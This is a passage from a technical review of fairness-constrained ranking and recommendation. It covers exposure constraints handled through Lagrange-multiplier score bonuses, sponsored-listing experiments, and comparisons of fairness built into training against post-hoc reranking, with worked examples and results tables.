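The term $\lambda h$ is the same for every ranking. The rest is an ordinary DCG in which the multiplier $\lambda$ is added as a bonus to the score of each item from group B.

For any given $\lambda$, sorting by the adjusted score $s'_i = s_i + \lambda g_i$ maximises this expression. As with ordinary DCG, this follows from the rearrangement inequality. Swapping two items that are in the wrong order raises the total by the gap between their adjusted scores times the gap between their discounts, so only a sorted ranking can be the best. Randomising over rankings doesn't help, because the average of several rankings can't exceed the best of them.

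The maximum, $D(\lambda)$, is an upper limit on the DCG of every solution that meets the requirement, because such a solution gives B at least $h$ units and so the $\lambda$ term cannot reduce its total. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the lowest of these limits over all values of $\lambda$ equals the best attainable DCG. At that value of $\lambda$, every list in the optimal mixture is sorted by the adjusted score. If that $\lambda$ is above zero, B's average exposure is exactly $h$.

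Each further exposure constraint adds a term to the score, so an item that belongs to two protected groups receives two bonuses. Overlapping groups make hard quotas very difficult to optimise, but they cause no such difficulty when the constraint is on average exposure. The form of the bonus depends on what the constraint counts. Singh and Joachims' rule for clicks, for instance, counts exposure multiplied by relevance, so its multiplier raises or lowers a group's scores by a percentage instead of a fixed amount.

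The mixture can also contain far fewer lists than the general method for splitting a table of probabilities might produce. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) shows that a problem with $m$ constraints needs a mixture of at most $m+1$ solutions, so a problem with one exposure constraint needs at most two lists, however many items there are.

### Guaranteeing group B 44% of exposure

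In the four-item example (a1 0.9, a2 0.8, b1 0.7, b2 0.5), 44% of the exposure is 1.127 units. These are the limits on DCG at four values of the multiplier:

| Multiplier | Lists sorted by adjusted score | Limit on DCG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a1, a2, b1, b2 | 1.970 |
| 0.1 | a1, a2, b1, b2 or a1, b1, a2, b2 | 1.950 |
| 0.2 | a1, b1, a2, b2 or b1, a1, a2, b2 | 1.944 |
| 0.3 | b1, a1, a2, b2 or b1, a1, b2, a2 | 1.974 |

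The limit is lowest at 0.2, where a1 and b1 tie at 0.9. B gets 41.4% of the exposure if a1 goes first, which is too little, and 55.9% if b1 does, which is more than necessary. Showing the list that starts with b1 17.7% of the time gives B exactly 44% on average, with an expected DCG of 1.944. This DCG equals the limit, so no other ranking or mixture can do better.

| Choice | B's share of exposure | NDCG |
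|---|---|---|
| Bonus just below 0.2 | 41.4% | 0.993 |
| Bonus just above 0.2 | 55.9% | 0.956 |
| Best single list (a1, b1, b2, a2) | 44.1% | 0.983 |
| Optimal mixture | 44.0% on average | 0.987 |

Once a platform knows the bonus and the tie-breaking probability, it can produce the optimal mixture without a solver. It adds 0.2 to B's scores, sorts, and puts b1 first in 17.7% of ties. But if it uses a fixed bonus to produce a single list, it is limited to an NDCG of 0.956, although a list with 0.983 exists.

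The multiplier is also the rate at which DCG falls as B's guaranteed exposure rises. Each extra unit of exposure for B lowers DCG by 0.2, so each extra percentage point of the total lowers it by about 0.005. This rate is the same for every target between 41.4% and 55.9%. Raising the guarantee from 44% to equal exposure leaves the multiplier unchanged and only increases the share of ties that b1 wins, from 17.7% to 59.4%. In this range, the bonus alone can't determine how much exposure B gets.

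In *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963), Hugh Everett showed that any solution found with multipliers is optimal, but that multipliers won't find a solution to every problem. For ranking, this means that a list sorted by an adjusted score is the most accurate of all lists that give B at least as much exposure as it does. The five lists that a fixed bonus can produce here are therefore the best for their levels of exposure, and an optimiser with the same scores, discounts and exposure measure can only add lists for the levels in between.

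Operations researchers call points that some weighted sum can reach "supported" and the others "unsupported", as *ParetoChat* (2026) explains. The list a1, b1, b2, a2 is unsupported. Brooks and Geoffrion note that the usual conditions for suitable multipliers to exist don't cover discrete choices, and a single list is a discrete choice. They also suggest the remedy used above, treating the weights in the linear programme as probabilities. They argue that where randomising is acceptable, the problem should have allowed it from the start.

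The gaps in exposure between supported lists shrink as lists grow. Swapping the top two items moves 14 percentage points of exposure in a list of four, but only about 5 in a list of 20. The gaps also shrink when a requirement covers many lists, as FARO's results showed. A fixed bonus can then come very close to the target without a random draw.

### Finding the multiplier

With one constraint, a platform can find the multiplier by repeated sorting. Lu, Zhang and Zhu (2024), in *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking*, first check whether the unadjusted list already meets the requirement. If it doesn't, they try a multiplier of 1 and double it until the sorted list complies. They then repeatedly halve the interval between the highest multiplier known to fail and the lowest known to work, until it is very narrow. They use the upper end for the final list, so it always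 complies. In the four-item case, this procedure would approach 0.2 from above and return b1, a1, a2, b2, which overshoots the target.

The loss was far smaller in their simulations, which used random scores and larger problems. The simulations maximised revenue while requiring a list to keep 95% of the highest attainable relevance. With 10 places and 50 candidates, the sorted list earned on average 0.83% less revenue than the best single list. With 50 places and 500 candidates, the shortfall was 0.027%, and the search took 0.011 seconds, compared with 0.337 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver. Real scores may leave wider gaps than independent random numbers, particularly if one group's scores cluster far below another's.

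Having several constraints makes the search harder, because changing one multiplier affects how much exposure the other groups receive. The alternative is to calculate the multipliers in advance. Shah, Soni and Chevalier (2017), in *Online Ranking with Constraints*, did this for a web portal that had promised its publishing partners a certain number of clicks. They solved a linear programme on a sample of past sessions and used its multipliers for all later sessions, recalculating them whenever the promises or the prediction model changed. They proved that, under suitable assumptions, the loss of engagement is roughly proportional to the fraction of sessions used for the sample.

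Tkachenko and colleagues wanted each user's own list to meet the constraints, so different users needed different multipliers. They solved the programme offline for a sample of users. For a new user, they took a weighted average of the multipliers of the ten most similar users in the sample, added the resulting bonuses to the scores and sorted.

They tested this on films from MovieLens and news articles from a dataset called YOW. The film lists had to give four subjects, such as racial issues and science fiction, a minimum share of exposure and keep the average release year from falling below 1990. The news lists had minimum shares for three topics and maximum shares for five. The system ranked 50, 500 or 1,000 items out of 1,000 candidates. Averaged over the three lengths, their regression estimates imply these rates of compliance with the constraints:

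| Multipliers | MovieLens (250 test users) | YOW (6 test users) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved for each user | 97% | 97% |
| Predicted from similar users | 95% | 90% |
| One average for everyone | 80% | 90% |
| None | 13% | 56% |

Prediction was fast enough to rank all 1,000 items within 50 milliseconds, while solving for each user's multipliers typically took more than 4,000 times as long. Even individually solved multipliers didn't always meet the target, because a sort can break a tie in favour of a list that misses it. Tkachenko and colleagues reduced this problem by making every bonus slightly larger than calculated.

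The constraints reduce accuracy only slightly. On MovieLens, lists without a bonus had about 0.3% more predicted utility than lists with predicted multipliers, and this was the only significant difference in utility. The MovieLens results are good evidence that predicted multipliers can replace a solver. The YOW results are much weaker evidence, because six users are too few to rule out a difference of 10 percentage points in compliance or almost 3% in utility. The finding that one average multiplier does as well as personal ones on YOW therefore deserves little weight.

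The average multiplier did worse on MovieLens because users' lists need different bonuses. If one list needs a bonus of 0.05 and another needs 0.35, a bonus of 0.2 is too large for the first and too small for the second. But in this comparison, every list had to meet the constraint. If a platform only requires a certain total exposure across all lists, the derivation gives a single multiplier, and the same bonus for everyone is optimal. This multiplier isn't generally the average of the users' individual multipliers, so the platform would have to calculate it from all the lists together, as Shah and colleagues do.

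### A live test on sponsored listings

The best field evidence for this method comes from advertising, not fairness. Lu and colleagues worked with a large online marketplace that shows sponsored items below the product a shopper is viewing. The marketplace earns a commission on each sale and an optional extra fee from sellers for prominence. It wanted more revenue without filling the page with irrelevant items.

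Their method maximises expected revenue while keeping at least 90% or 95% of the highest attainable relevance, which they measure by the predicted chance of a purchase. Items are sorted by

$$v_i + \mu r_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is expected revenue, $r_i$ is the chance of a purchase and $\mu$ is a multiplier found separately for each page. The marketplace's existing score was expected commission plus a fixed weight times the expected advertising fee. Its engineers had tuned that score since 2020.

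The test ran for 19 days in April and May 2022 on the marketplace's desktop site, with about 32 million shoppers randomly assigned to three equal groups. The changes below are per shopper, relative to the existing score.

| Measure | 90% of relevance | 95% of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace revenue | +1.80% (p < 0.03) | +0.81% (p = 0.32) |
| Number of purchases | +1.55% (p < 0.001) | +3.22% (p < 0.001) |
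| Total value of sales | +1.39% (p = 0.11) | +2.96% (p < 0.001) |
| Average price paid | −0.20% | −0.23% |

Purchases rose significantly in both groups. The average price didn't rise, so any increase in revenue didn't come from steering shoppers towards expensive items. Revenue rose significantly only with the 90% requirement. The marketplace adopted the method in January 2023, after a second test.

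Both methods sort by a score, although Lu and colleagues present the result as a victory of linear programming over score-based ranking. The new score differs from the old one in two ways: its multiplier adapts to each page, and it gives credit for a likely purchase regardless of the price or fee. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. A fixed weight on the chance of a purchase, tuned as carefully as the old score, might have produced part of the gain. The result still shows that a score derived from a constrained problem can work within a live system's time limit and improve on a heavily tuned heuristic.

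They also calculated multipliers for constraints across a whole day of page views, including inventory limits and revenue targets for 5,408 sellers. This programme had more than 265 million unknowns, and the fastest solver took about seven and a half hours. That is too slow for a page request but feasible overnight, and the multipliers are then added to the next day's scores as bonuses or penalties. They report no live test of this version.

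### Prices when fairness is a cost

Many fairness measures are not fixed limits on exposure. They impose a cost that grows as the distribution becomes less equal. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *The Attention Market*, extend the idea of a price per group to such measures. They describe reranking as a market in which users spend a limited number of places on items, and each provider group $g$ has a price $f_g$. Their theorem states that the lists with the best balance of total score and fairness cost are those that give each user the $K$ items with the highest values of

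$$s_{u,i} - f_g ,$$

where $s_{u,i}$ is the base score of item $i$ for user $u$. A group that already receives a lot pays a higher price, and a negative price is a subsidy.

Adjusting scores this way works if the fairness penalty is convex, meaning that its marginal increase never shrinks as a group receives more. The adjustment for each group is then the marginal penalty for a small change in that group's share near the optimum. Unlike the multiplier for a fixed limit, this adjustment depends on the final distribution, so the platform can't calculate it from the fairness formula without knowing how much each group ends up with.

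In its exact form, the theorem assumes a fixed list length and a fixed set of users and items, and it considers only whether an item appears, not its position. Each item is either included or left out, so a convex cost function doesn't guarantee that suitable Lagrange multipliers exist, as Brooks and Geoffrion warned. The equivalence holds if the system can randomise, and it may be a good approximation over many users.

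Xu and colleagues measure what a group receives by adding up the scores of its displayed items. A high-scoring item therefore affects the fairness measure more than a low-scoring one, so the correct adjustment is a percentage of the score. Suppose two users each have one place to fill. The first has an item scored 0.90 from a rich group and one scored 0.80 from a poor group, and the second has items from the same groups scored 0.20 and 0.15. Reducing the rich group's scores by 15% changes the first user's choice but not the second's. A flat reduction must exceed 0.10 to change the first choice, and it then changes the second as well. A flat reduction is correct if the fairness measure counts places instead of scores.

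The theorem also requires a convex cost, but the cost formula in *The Attention Market* is concave for some of the fairness measures it is meant to cover, including α-fairness, a common family of measures that favours poorer groups. The algorithm built on the theorem corrects for this by reversing the sign of the price, turning it into a subsidy that is largest for the poorest groups. This correction is sensible, but the theorem doesn't apply to those measures with the cost as originally written.

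The same structure appears outside ranking. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) studies decisions about which cases to block, with limits on the total value blocked and on the difference in complaints between two groups. Its optimal rule also applies an adjustment for each group and breaks ties at random.

### Where the equivalence fails

The sorting step relies on one discount for all items. Suppose item x is worth 0.90 in first place and 0.85 in second, because its bright picture attracts attention anywhere, while item y is worth 0.70 in first place and 0.35 in second. Sorting by first-place value puts x on top, for a total of 1.25, but putting y on top gives 1.55. The multipliers are still valid in such cases, but the platform has to match items to places instead of sorting. The standard matching method takes on the order of $n^3$ steps, which Shah and colleagues consider practical for 20 to 200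 items. Tkachenko and colleagues point out that sorting remains exact under a weaker condition than a shared discount, namely that the items can be arranged so that, in every pair, the earlier item gains at least as much from a higher place as the later one.

The same difficulty can arise when accuracy and fairness are measured differently. If accuracy uses the logarithmic discount but fairness counts items in the top ten, the bonus should apply only in the first ten places, which a single adjusted score per item cannot represent.

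The attention an item gets may also depend on the other items, for example if users stop reading once they find what they want. A mediocre item then gets more exposure below a poor result than below an excellent one. *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (2022) handles such a browsing model with a geometric method that finds the whole frontier in roughly $n^3$ steps. In generative recommenders, each chosen item changes the relevance scores of the items that could follow, so *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) updates the multiplier after every choice. A larger update reacts faster to a missed target but disturbs relevance more.

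A hard quota on each list rules out the mixture of rankings that made rescoring exact. If every list must give group B at least 44% of the exposure, the platform needs the ranking a1, b1, b2, a2. The greedy reranker described earlier can build it without a solver.

The equivalence also fails when the fairness measure judges each list separately and ignores the direction of the imbalance. The linear programme's solution for equal exposure alternates between a list that favours A and one that favours B. The differences cancel on average, but the absolute gaps within each list don't. The expected absolute gap between the groups' average exposures is 0.178 for this mixture, compared with 0.150 for the single list a1, b1, b2, a2, which is also more accurate (0.983 against 0.971). For a similar measure weighted by relevance, *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) proves that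 no fixed scoring function can always achieve the best balance between accuracy and fairness.

Non-linear measures of average exposure are easier to handle. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) uses a quadratic measure, which penalises large departures from the target more than proportionally. Its geometric algorithm calculates the whole frontier in less time than a linear programme takes to find one end of it. Score adjustments still exist at each point on the frontier, but they vary from item to item and often leave many items tied, so the solution depends mostly on the proportions in which rankings are mixed.

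A platform can have the wrong multiplier even when all the mathematical conditions hold. In a short list, a small error near a tie can sharply change a group's exposure. When a target covers many lists with different score gaps, errors average out only if they don't all go in the same direction. Retraining can cause errors that do, because a change in the scale of the scores weakens or strengthens every bonus at once.

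## Building fairness into the trained score, or adding it afterwards

A carefully chosen bonus may no longer work well after the recommender is retrained. Building fairness into training avoids this problem because the recommender learns scores that already include the correction, and the platform only has to sort them. Many researchers also expect this approach to balance accuracy and fairness better than a correction made afterwards. But neither approach does consistently better in experiments that compare them, and a theorem from June 2026 shows that a model that scores items one at a time can't always produce the best lists, however well it is trained.

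### How a recommender learns fairer scores

A recommender learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is high when its scores put the wrong items on top. The most direct way to train for fairness is to add a penalty:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{accuracy}} + C \times L_{\text{unfairness}} .$$

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, use a penalty based on the squared difference between two groups' average exposure. Because positions have no gradient, they calculate exposure from the scores themselves. If $h_i$ is the score that the model gives item $i$, its exposure is

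$$e_i = \frac{\exp(h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j)} .$$

To apply the penalty only to the top $K$ places, the algorithm multiplies each exposure by a factor close to 1 for scores above a cut-off and close to 0 for scores below it. The cut-off is the score of the item in place $K+1$. Sorting every user's items at every training step would be slow, so the algorithm keeps an estimate of each user's cut-off and updates it gradually.

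They tested the method on films from MovieLens and Netflix. The disadvantaged groups were horror films, documentaries and films made before 1990. At the same level of unfairness, the method had a higher NDCG in the top 50, 100 and 200 than five competing methods did. All five also address fairness during training, so the result doesn't show that doing so is better than reranking afterwards.

Another weakness of the fairness results is that Zhang and colleagues evaluate fairness with the same exposure formula. In the four-item list used so far, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for group A and 0.7 and 0.5 for group B, the formula gives a gap of 0.061 between the groups' average exposures. Multiplying every score by ten raises the gap to 0.399 without changing the order. A model can therefore appear fairer because its scores are closer together, even if no item changes place.

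Other methods change how much each training example counts and leave the loss formula as it is. *FairDiverse* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software toolkit for comparing fairness methods, describes several. Reweighting methods give more weight to examples from groups that the model serves badly. A resampling method, FairNeg, changes how often each group's items appear as examples of what a user did not choose.

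Engineers have to find the right value for a fixed penalty weight $C$ by trial, as they do for a fixed bonus. Constrained training instead sets a limit on unfairness and learns the weight, which is again a multiplier. After each step, the multiplier rises if the model exceeds the limit and falls if the model is below it. But each step uses only a small random batch of users, so the measured unfairness fluctuates, which makes the multiplier fluctuate too.

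Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, reduce these jumps. Let $u$ be the current multiplier and $c$ the amount by which a batch exceeds the limit, which is negative if the batch is within it. A standard method replaces $u$ with $\max(0,\, u + \rho c)$, where $\rho$ sets the strength of the reaction. Their method moves only a fraction $\beta$ of the way:

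$$u_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,u + \beta \max(0,\; u + \rho c) .$$

Suppose the multiplier is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 1. One batch exceeds the limit by 0.3, and the next is 0.4 below it. Under the standard update, the multiplier goes to 0.5 and then to 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it goes to 0.23 and then to 0.207.

On three general optimisation problems, the multiplier moved 108 to 196 times less than with full replacement. With the steadier multiplier, constraint violations were smaller on one problem and larger on the other two. Liu and colleagues also apply the method to fair ranking and report competitive accuracy. Their convergence proof covers only convex problems with linear constraints, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. Even on the problems it covers, noise from a fixed batch size leaves an error that more training doesn't remove.

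Another approach trains a stochastic ranking. A Plackett–Luce model fills the list from the top, drawing each item at random from those that remain. It draws item $i$ with probability $\exp(h_i)$ divided by the sum of $\exp(h_j)$ over all remaining items $j$. For first place, this is the formula Zhang and colleagues use for exposure, so their measure is an item's chance of coming first. In the four-item example, a1 comes first in 29% of lists, or in 66% if every score is multiplied by ten.

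These probabilities change smoothly with the scores, so training can make better lists more likely by using the same idea as the gradient search described earlier. But the gradient is noisy because it depends on which lists the algorithm draws, so researchers have developed less noisy estimators, such as PL-RELAX.

### The argument for training

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to train a model for fairness rather than correct its scores afterwards. First, a reranker starts from scores learned without regard to fairness, which they think makes it hard to reach the best accuracy for a given level of fairness. Training for fairness, they argue, guarantees a Pareto-optimal result because it optimises accuracy and fairness together. Second, a reranker needs data on each item's group when it produces a list.

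Their theorem guarantees only that training approaches a point where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the loss. A much better solution may exist elsewhere. Even the best parameters give only the best ranking the model can produce. Most trained recommenders score each item and sort by score, so the argument depends on whether sorting by score can produce the best lists.

### Lists that no fixed score can produce

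Singh and colleagues prove that they often can't. In their setting, relevance $r$ can stand for the chance that a user interacts with an item once they have seen it. An item in position $j$ then has an expected interaction of $v_j r$, where $v_j$ is the discount of the position. Accuracy $U$ is the sum of these values, which is DCG. Unfairness is the absolute gap between the groups' averages in one list:

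$$V = \left|\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} v_{j(i)}\, r_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B} v_{j(i)}\, r_i\right| ,$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of items and $j(i)$ is the position of item $i$. The aim is to maximise $\alpha U - (1-\alpha)V$ on average over lists, so $\alpha$ is the weight on accuracy.

A score may depend on an item's true relevance and its group, and its designer may know how often every kind of list occurs. The only restriction is that an item's score cannot depend on the other items in the list. Singh and colleagues call a pair of accuracy and fairness measures "scorable" if, for every collection of items, some score achieves the best possible average. They prove that their pair is not scorable for any $\alpha$ below 1, given a discount such as the logarithmic one.

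The proof uses a case where each group has only one type of item and every item has a relevance of 1. Every order then has the same DCG, so the orders differ only in unfairness. A fixed score can only put all of A's items first or all of B's. Lists of three items are enough to show the problem.

| Items in the list | Gap with A first | Gap with B first | Gap with the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
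| One from A, two from B | 0.435 | 0.315 | 0.119 (b, a, b) |
| Two from A, one from B | 0.315 | 0.435 | 0.119 (a, b, a) |

Putting the smaller group first creates the larger gap, because its average then depends heavily on the valuable first place. The score doesn't depend on how many items each group has in the list, so whichever group it favours will be the smaller one in some lists. Reversing those lists would make them fairer. The same argument applies to plain exposure, because all items have a relevance of 1.

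Making the scores random doesn't help if the noise in each item's score is independent. In a list where A is the smaller group, there is some chance that all of A's items come first. A ranking rule could reverse the list in that case and otherwise copy the random score's ranking, which would lower the average gap. So no score with independent noise is optimal, including those from Plackett–Luce models.

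The loss can be large. For lists of nine items drawn from two equally relevant types, Singh and colleagues estimate that the loss is about 0.30 even with the best score when only fairness counts. That is roughly the gap in a list that puts all four items from one group above all five from the other. The loss shrinks as accuracy gets more weight. It also shrinks as the two types differ more in relevance, because accuracy then determines most of the order.

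The theorem covers a model trained for fairness only if the model scores each item separately. It doesn't apply to a model that takes all the candidates as input, because such a model can score the same item differently in different lists.

### Trained scores against greedy and beam search

Singh and colleagues tested how much a fixed score loses in a more complex case by drawing lists of eight items from five types. The types had relevance from 1 to 5 and alternated between the two groups. The researchers found the true optimum by checking all 40,320 possible orders of eight items. They also checked all 120 orders in which a fixed score can rank the five types, and trained a Plackett–Luce model on 50,000 lists.

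The trained model performed almost exactly as well as the best fixed score, and both were clearly worse than the optimum. The shortfall therefore came from scoring items separately rather than from poor training.

A greedy reranker did better. It sorts each group by relevance and, at each position, adds the next item from whichever group gives the partial list the higher value of $\alpha U - (1-\alpha)V$. Its lists were close to the optimum when accuracy had more than half the weight, but it did worse when fairness had more weight, because it can't undo early choices.

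Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial lists at once. With a width of four, each step extends the four best partial lists with the next item from each group, compares the eight results and keeps the best four. A list of eight items requires at most 64 comparisons. Beam search came closer to the optimum than the greedy method, especially when fairness had most of the weight. Neither method can change the order within a group, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

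The researchers ran a second test on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants scored from 1 to 10 for risk of violence. They treated the risk score as relevance and ranked lists of ten people, with African-American and Caucasian defendants as the two groups. The rerankers used relevance predicted by gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees. These predictions explained 79% of the variation in the true scores. Beam search had the best results overall, and the greedy method matched it once accuracy had more than half the weight. The Plackett–Luce model was never better than beam search, and at low values of $\alpha$ it lost much more accuracy in reducing unfairness.

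This comparison is harder to interpret than the first because the models also differed. The Plackett–Luce model was linear, and gradient boosting can learn patterns that a linear model can't, although Singh and colleagues describe the two as equally powerful. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the Plackett–Luce model performed almost as well as the rerankers when only accuracy counted.

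On German credit data, where the relevance model was a simple logistic regression, both rerankers again had better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the trained scores. A second training algorithm gave results similar to the first, so a training failure is unlikely to explain the difference. But the researchers had also added randomness to the rerankers to cope with poor relevance estimates, an adjustment the trained models lacked.

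The results on MovieLens were the least favourable to reranking. When relevance was estimated with a linear model, which explained only 9% of the variation in ratings, greedy and beam search did about as well as the Plackett–Luce model. They did better with gradient boosting, which explained 11%. The advantage of searching over whole lists therefore depends on how informative the relevance estimates are. Singh and colleagues point out that a platform with a separate reranker can replace the relevance model without retraining anything for fairness.

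They also state limits to their conclusion. Training may be enough for fairness rules that apply to the scores themselves, such as a rule that scores must not reveal an item's group. They expect similar losses under some other accuracy measures, such as mean average precision, but the theorem doesn't cover those. They present the greedy method, beam search and the Plackett–Luce model as representatives of their families, so the experiments don't compare the best available methods.

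### Why an adjusted score can still be optimal

The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that a base score plus a multiplier gives the constrained optimum, because that result concerns average exposure rather than the absolute gap in every list. The multiplier may also vary between users or lists when each has its own constraint, whereas the theorem requires one score for all lists.

The three-item lists show how much each difference matters. If the two kinds of list in the table are equally common, a fixed score has an average gap of 0.375. Choosing a different bonus for each list, so that the larger group always goes first, would reduce the gap to 0.315. The best orders have a gap of 0.119, but no bonus can produce them, because equally relevant items from one group always move together. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from the absolute gap, not from using the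 same score everywhere. If only the average mattered, tossing a coin to decide which group goes first would bring the gap to zero.

The example is extreme, because real items in a group rarely have identical relevance. When scores within a group differ, a bonus can mix the two groups in the ranking, as it did in the four-item list.

An appendix to the paper examines fairness across many lists, taking the absolute value only after averaging. The multiplier result should hold in this case, yet Singh and colleagues report that scoring is still suboptimal. With equal weight on accuracy and fairness, the best score achieved a value of 6.47, compared with 6.61 for a linear programme.

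The difference arises because the appendix tests only fixed scores that never give two types of item the same value, while the optimal adjusted score usually needs a tie and a random rule to break it. The measure is exposure multiplied by relevance, so the right bonus is a percentage. The five types from before have relevances of 1, 3 and 5 in group A and 2 and 4 in group B. Raising group B's scores by 25% makes the items with a relevance of 4 tie with those of 5. With a logarithmic discount, putting the 4s above the 5s in about 44% of lists closes the average gap, and no other ranking rule that closes it has a higher DCG. A fixed score is therefore enough for this kind of fairness, provided that the platform breaks ties at random.

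The appendix's figures also contain a mistake. When accuracy has a weight of 0.8, the linear programme's supposed optimum is 10.57, but the best fixed score reaches 10.60. The fixed score also exceeds the supposed optimum at 0.9. A true optimum would be at least as high as the fixed score's result, because the lists that the fixed score produced were also available to the linear programme.

### Direct comparisons of the two families

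The FairDiverse toolkit offers 29 fairness and diversity methods for search and recommendation. In its published results for Steam games, with game categories as the providers, every reranker was fairer than every method that acts during training. In lists of ten, the Gini index, where lower is fairer, was between 0.137 and 0.525 for nine rerankers and between 0.667 and 0.750 for eight training methods.

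These figures don't show that reranking is better. The training methods used one base recommender and the rerankers another, and the results don't include either recommender without a correction. All methods ran with default settings. NDCG is based on held-out behaviour for the training methods but on the original list for the rerankers. Xu and colleagues state that comparing the models was not their aim.

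Comparing the rerankers is more informative, because they all started from the same lists. CP-Fair, which uses a greedy method, kept 99.8% of the original quality with a Gini index of 0.442. FairRec+ was worse on both measures, at 97.7% and 0.525. The min-regularizer, one of the simplest rules, was by far the fairest, at 0.137, but kept only 92.7% of the quality.

The toolkit also supports prompting a language model to rank items fairly, which requires no training. With Llama 3, Qwen2 and Mistral, all old models by now, NDCG was about 0.03, compared with 0.27 to 0.32 for the methods that require training.

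*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) has a better comparison, with baselines built from their original code and with reference to FairDiverse. It applies four training methods and four rerankers to the same base recommenders. The providers are brands or brewers, and each list has 20 items. The table includes three of the eight methods, which are enough to show the pattern. SDRO and FairDual reweight during training, and CPFair is a reranker. Each cell gives NDCG on held-out behaviour, then the Gini index.

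| Dataset and base recommender | No correction | SDRO | FairDual | CPFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, BPRMF | 0.1000 / 0.7260 | 0.0935 / 0.6305 | 0.0934 / 0.6457 | 0.0932 / 0.6426 |
| Movies & TV, BPRMF | 0.1137 / 0.7727 | 0.0995 / 0.6598 | 0.0969 / 0.6519 | 0.0944 / 0.6469 |
| RateBeer, BPRMF | 0.4952 / 0.9424 | 0.4152 / 0.8625 | timed out | 0.3909 / 0.8732 |
| Beauty, LightGCN | 0.1254 / 0.7102 | 0.1012 / 0.6624 | 0.1150 / 0.6875 | 0.1111 / 0.6529 |
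| Beauty, SGL | 0.1639 / 0.6973 | 0.1225 / 0.6627 | 0.1439 / 0.6577 | 0.1344 / 0.6562 |

Whether SDRO outperformed the established rerankers depended on the base recommender. With BPRMF, SDRO was more accurate and fairer than all of them on Beauty and RateBeer, although its lead in accuracy on Beauty was tiny. With LightGCN or SGL on Beauty, the reranker CPFair was more accurate and fairer than SDRO.

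The choice of fairness measure matters too. The study also reports the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of providers' exposure divided by the average, which gives more weight to providers with very high exposure. By this measure, CPFair was fairer than SDRO in all five settings.

Neither family is consistently better in these results, which show each method at only one operating point.

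### Where training has an advantage

Training has a practical advantage when a platform knows each item's group in its historical data but not when it produces a list. Unlike a quota or a group bonus, a trained model can use features correlated with the group. Pitoura and colleagues call such correlations redundant encoding and give the example of a postcode that reveals a person's likely ethnicity. The correction is only as accurate as these features, and using them can be unlawful. US law, for instance, forbids redlining, the practice of denying financial services to particular neighbourhoods. Some post-hoc methods also work without group labels, including popularity penalties and Healy's greedy reranker.

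Biased relevance estimates are another reason to intervene during training. If a recommender underestimates every item in a group by 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 corrects the error. If it underestimates only the group's newest items because few users have seen them, the same bonus also raises older items whose scores were already right. Training with more weight on the new items could improve their estimates directly. A penalty on unequal exposure is less useful here, because it raises the group's scores without identifying which items were underestimated. Singh and colleagues' theorem assumes that relevance is known, so it does not apply here.

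Training for fairness could also help when a platform discards good candidates before reranking begins. The retrieval model would have to change, since a fairer final ranker would still receive the same candidates. Xu and colleagues' benchmark can't measure this benefit because it scores every pair of user and item, so no candidates are lost. Post-hoc corrections can address the same problem if the platform applies them earlier. FairSync, one of the rerankers in the toolkit, guarantees groups a minimum at the retrieval stage, and LinkedIn reranked candidates after each of its scoring stages.

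Building fairness into training adds no computation when the platform produces a list, but a new fairness goal means retraining the whole recommender. Tuning can also be laborious. Zhang and colleagues list ten settings for their algorithm besides the penalty weight. Their method also handles only two groups.

### A trained adapter on a frozen recommender

*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* proposes a middle course. It leaves the trained recommender unchanged and adds a small neural network, called an adapter, that learns a bonus or penalty for each pair of user and item:

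$$s'_{u,i} = s_{u,i} + \Delta_{u,i} .$$

This method rescores items with a learned adjustment, $\Delta_{u,i}$, which the adapter calculates from the recommender's vectors for the user and the item. The adapter needs to know which provider owns each item during training but not afterwards. A new fairness goal requires retraining the adapter, but not the recommender. The standard version of the adapter has 2,113 parameters.

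Training the adapter requires a smooth substitute for sorting. The substitute repeatedly compares neighbouring items and partially swaps them if the lower one has a higher score. If the lower item's score is higher by $x$, the size of the swap is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan(10x)$. A difference of 0.1 gives a 75% swap, and larger differences bring the swap closer to 100%. This gives the probability of each item being in each position, from which the algorithm can calculate expected exposure and an approximate NDCG.

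The fairness part of the loss has separate terms for exposure between groups of providers and within them. The groups are the 20% of providers with the most past exposure, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%. Each group has a target of one third of all exposure. This treats individual providers unequally, because a provider in the top or bottom group would on average get three times as much exposure as one in the middle.

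In all five settings in the table above, the adapter had the highest NDCG of any fairness method and the lowest Gini index. Its NDCG fell by 4% to 13%, a loss that the study describes as negligible but many platforms would not accept. On Beauty with BPRMF, exposure became more equal by the Gini index but less equal by the coefficient of variation, which emphasises the most visible providers and rose from 2.07 to 2.25.

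The separate term for inequality within groups appears to be useful. On Beauty, CPFair moved the most exposure away from the top group, but much of it went to a few providers in the other two groups, and inequality within those groups rose. The adapter had lower inequality within groups than any other method.

A test of smaller and larger adapters on Beauty is the most relevant to the choice between simple and complex methods.

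| Adapter | Parameters | NDCG | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.7260 |
| No hidden layer | 65 | 0.0996 | 0.6585 |
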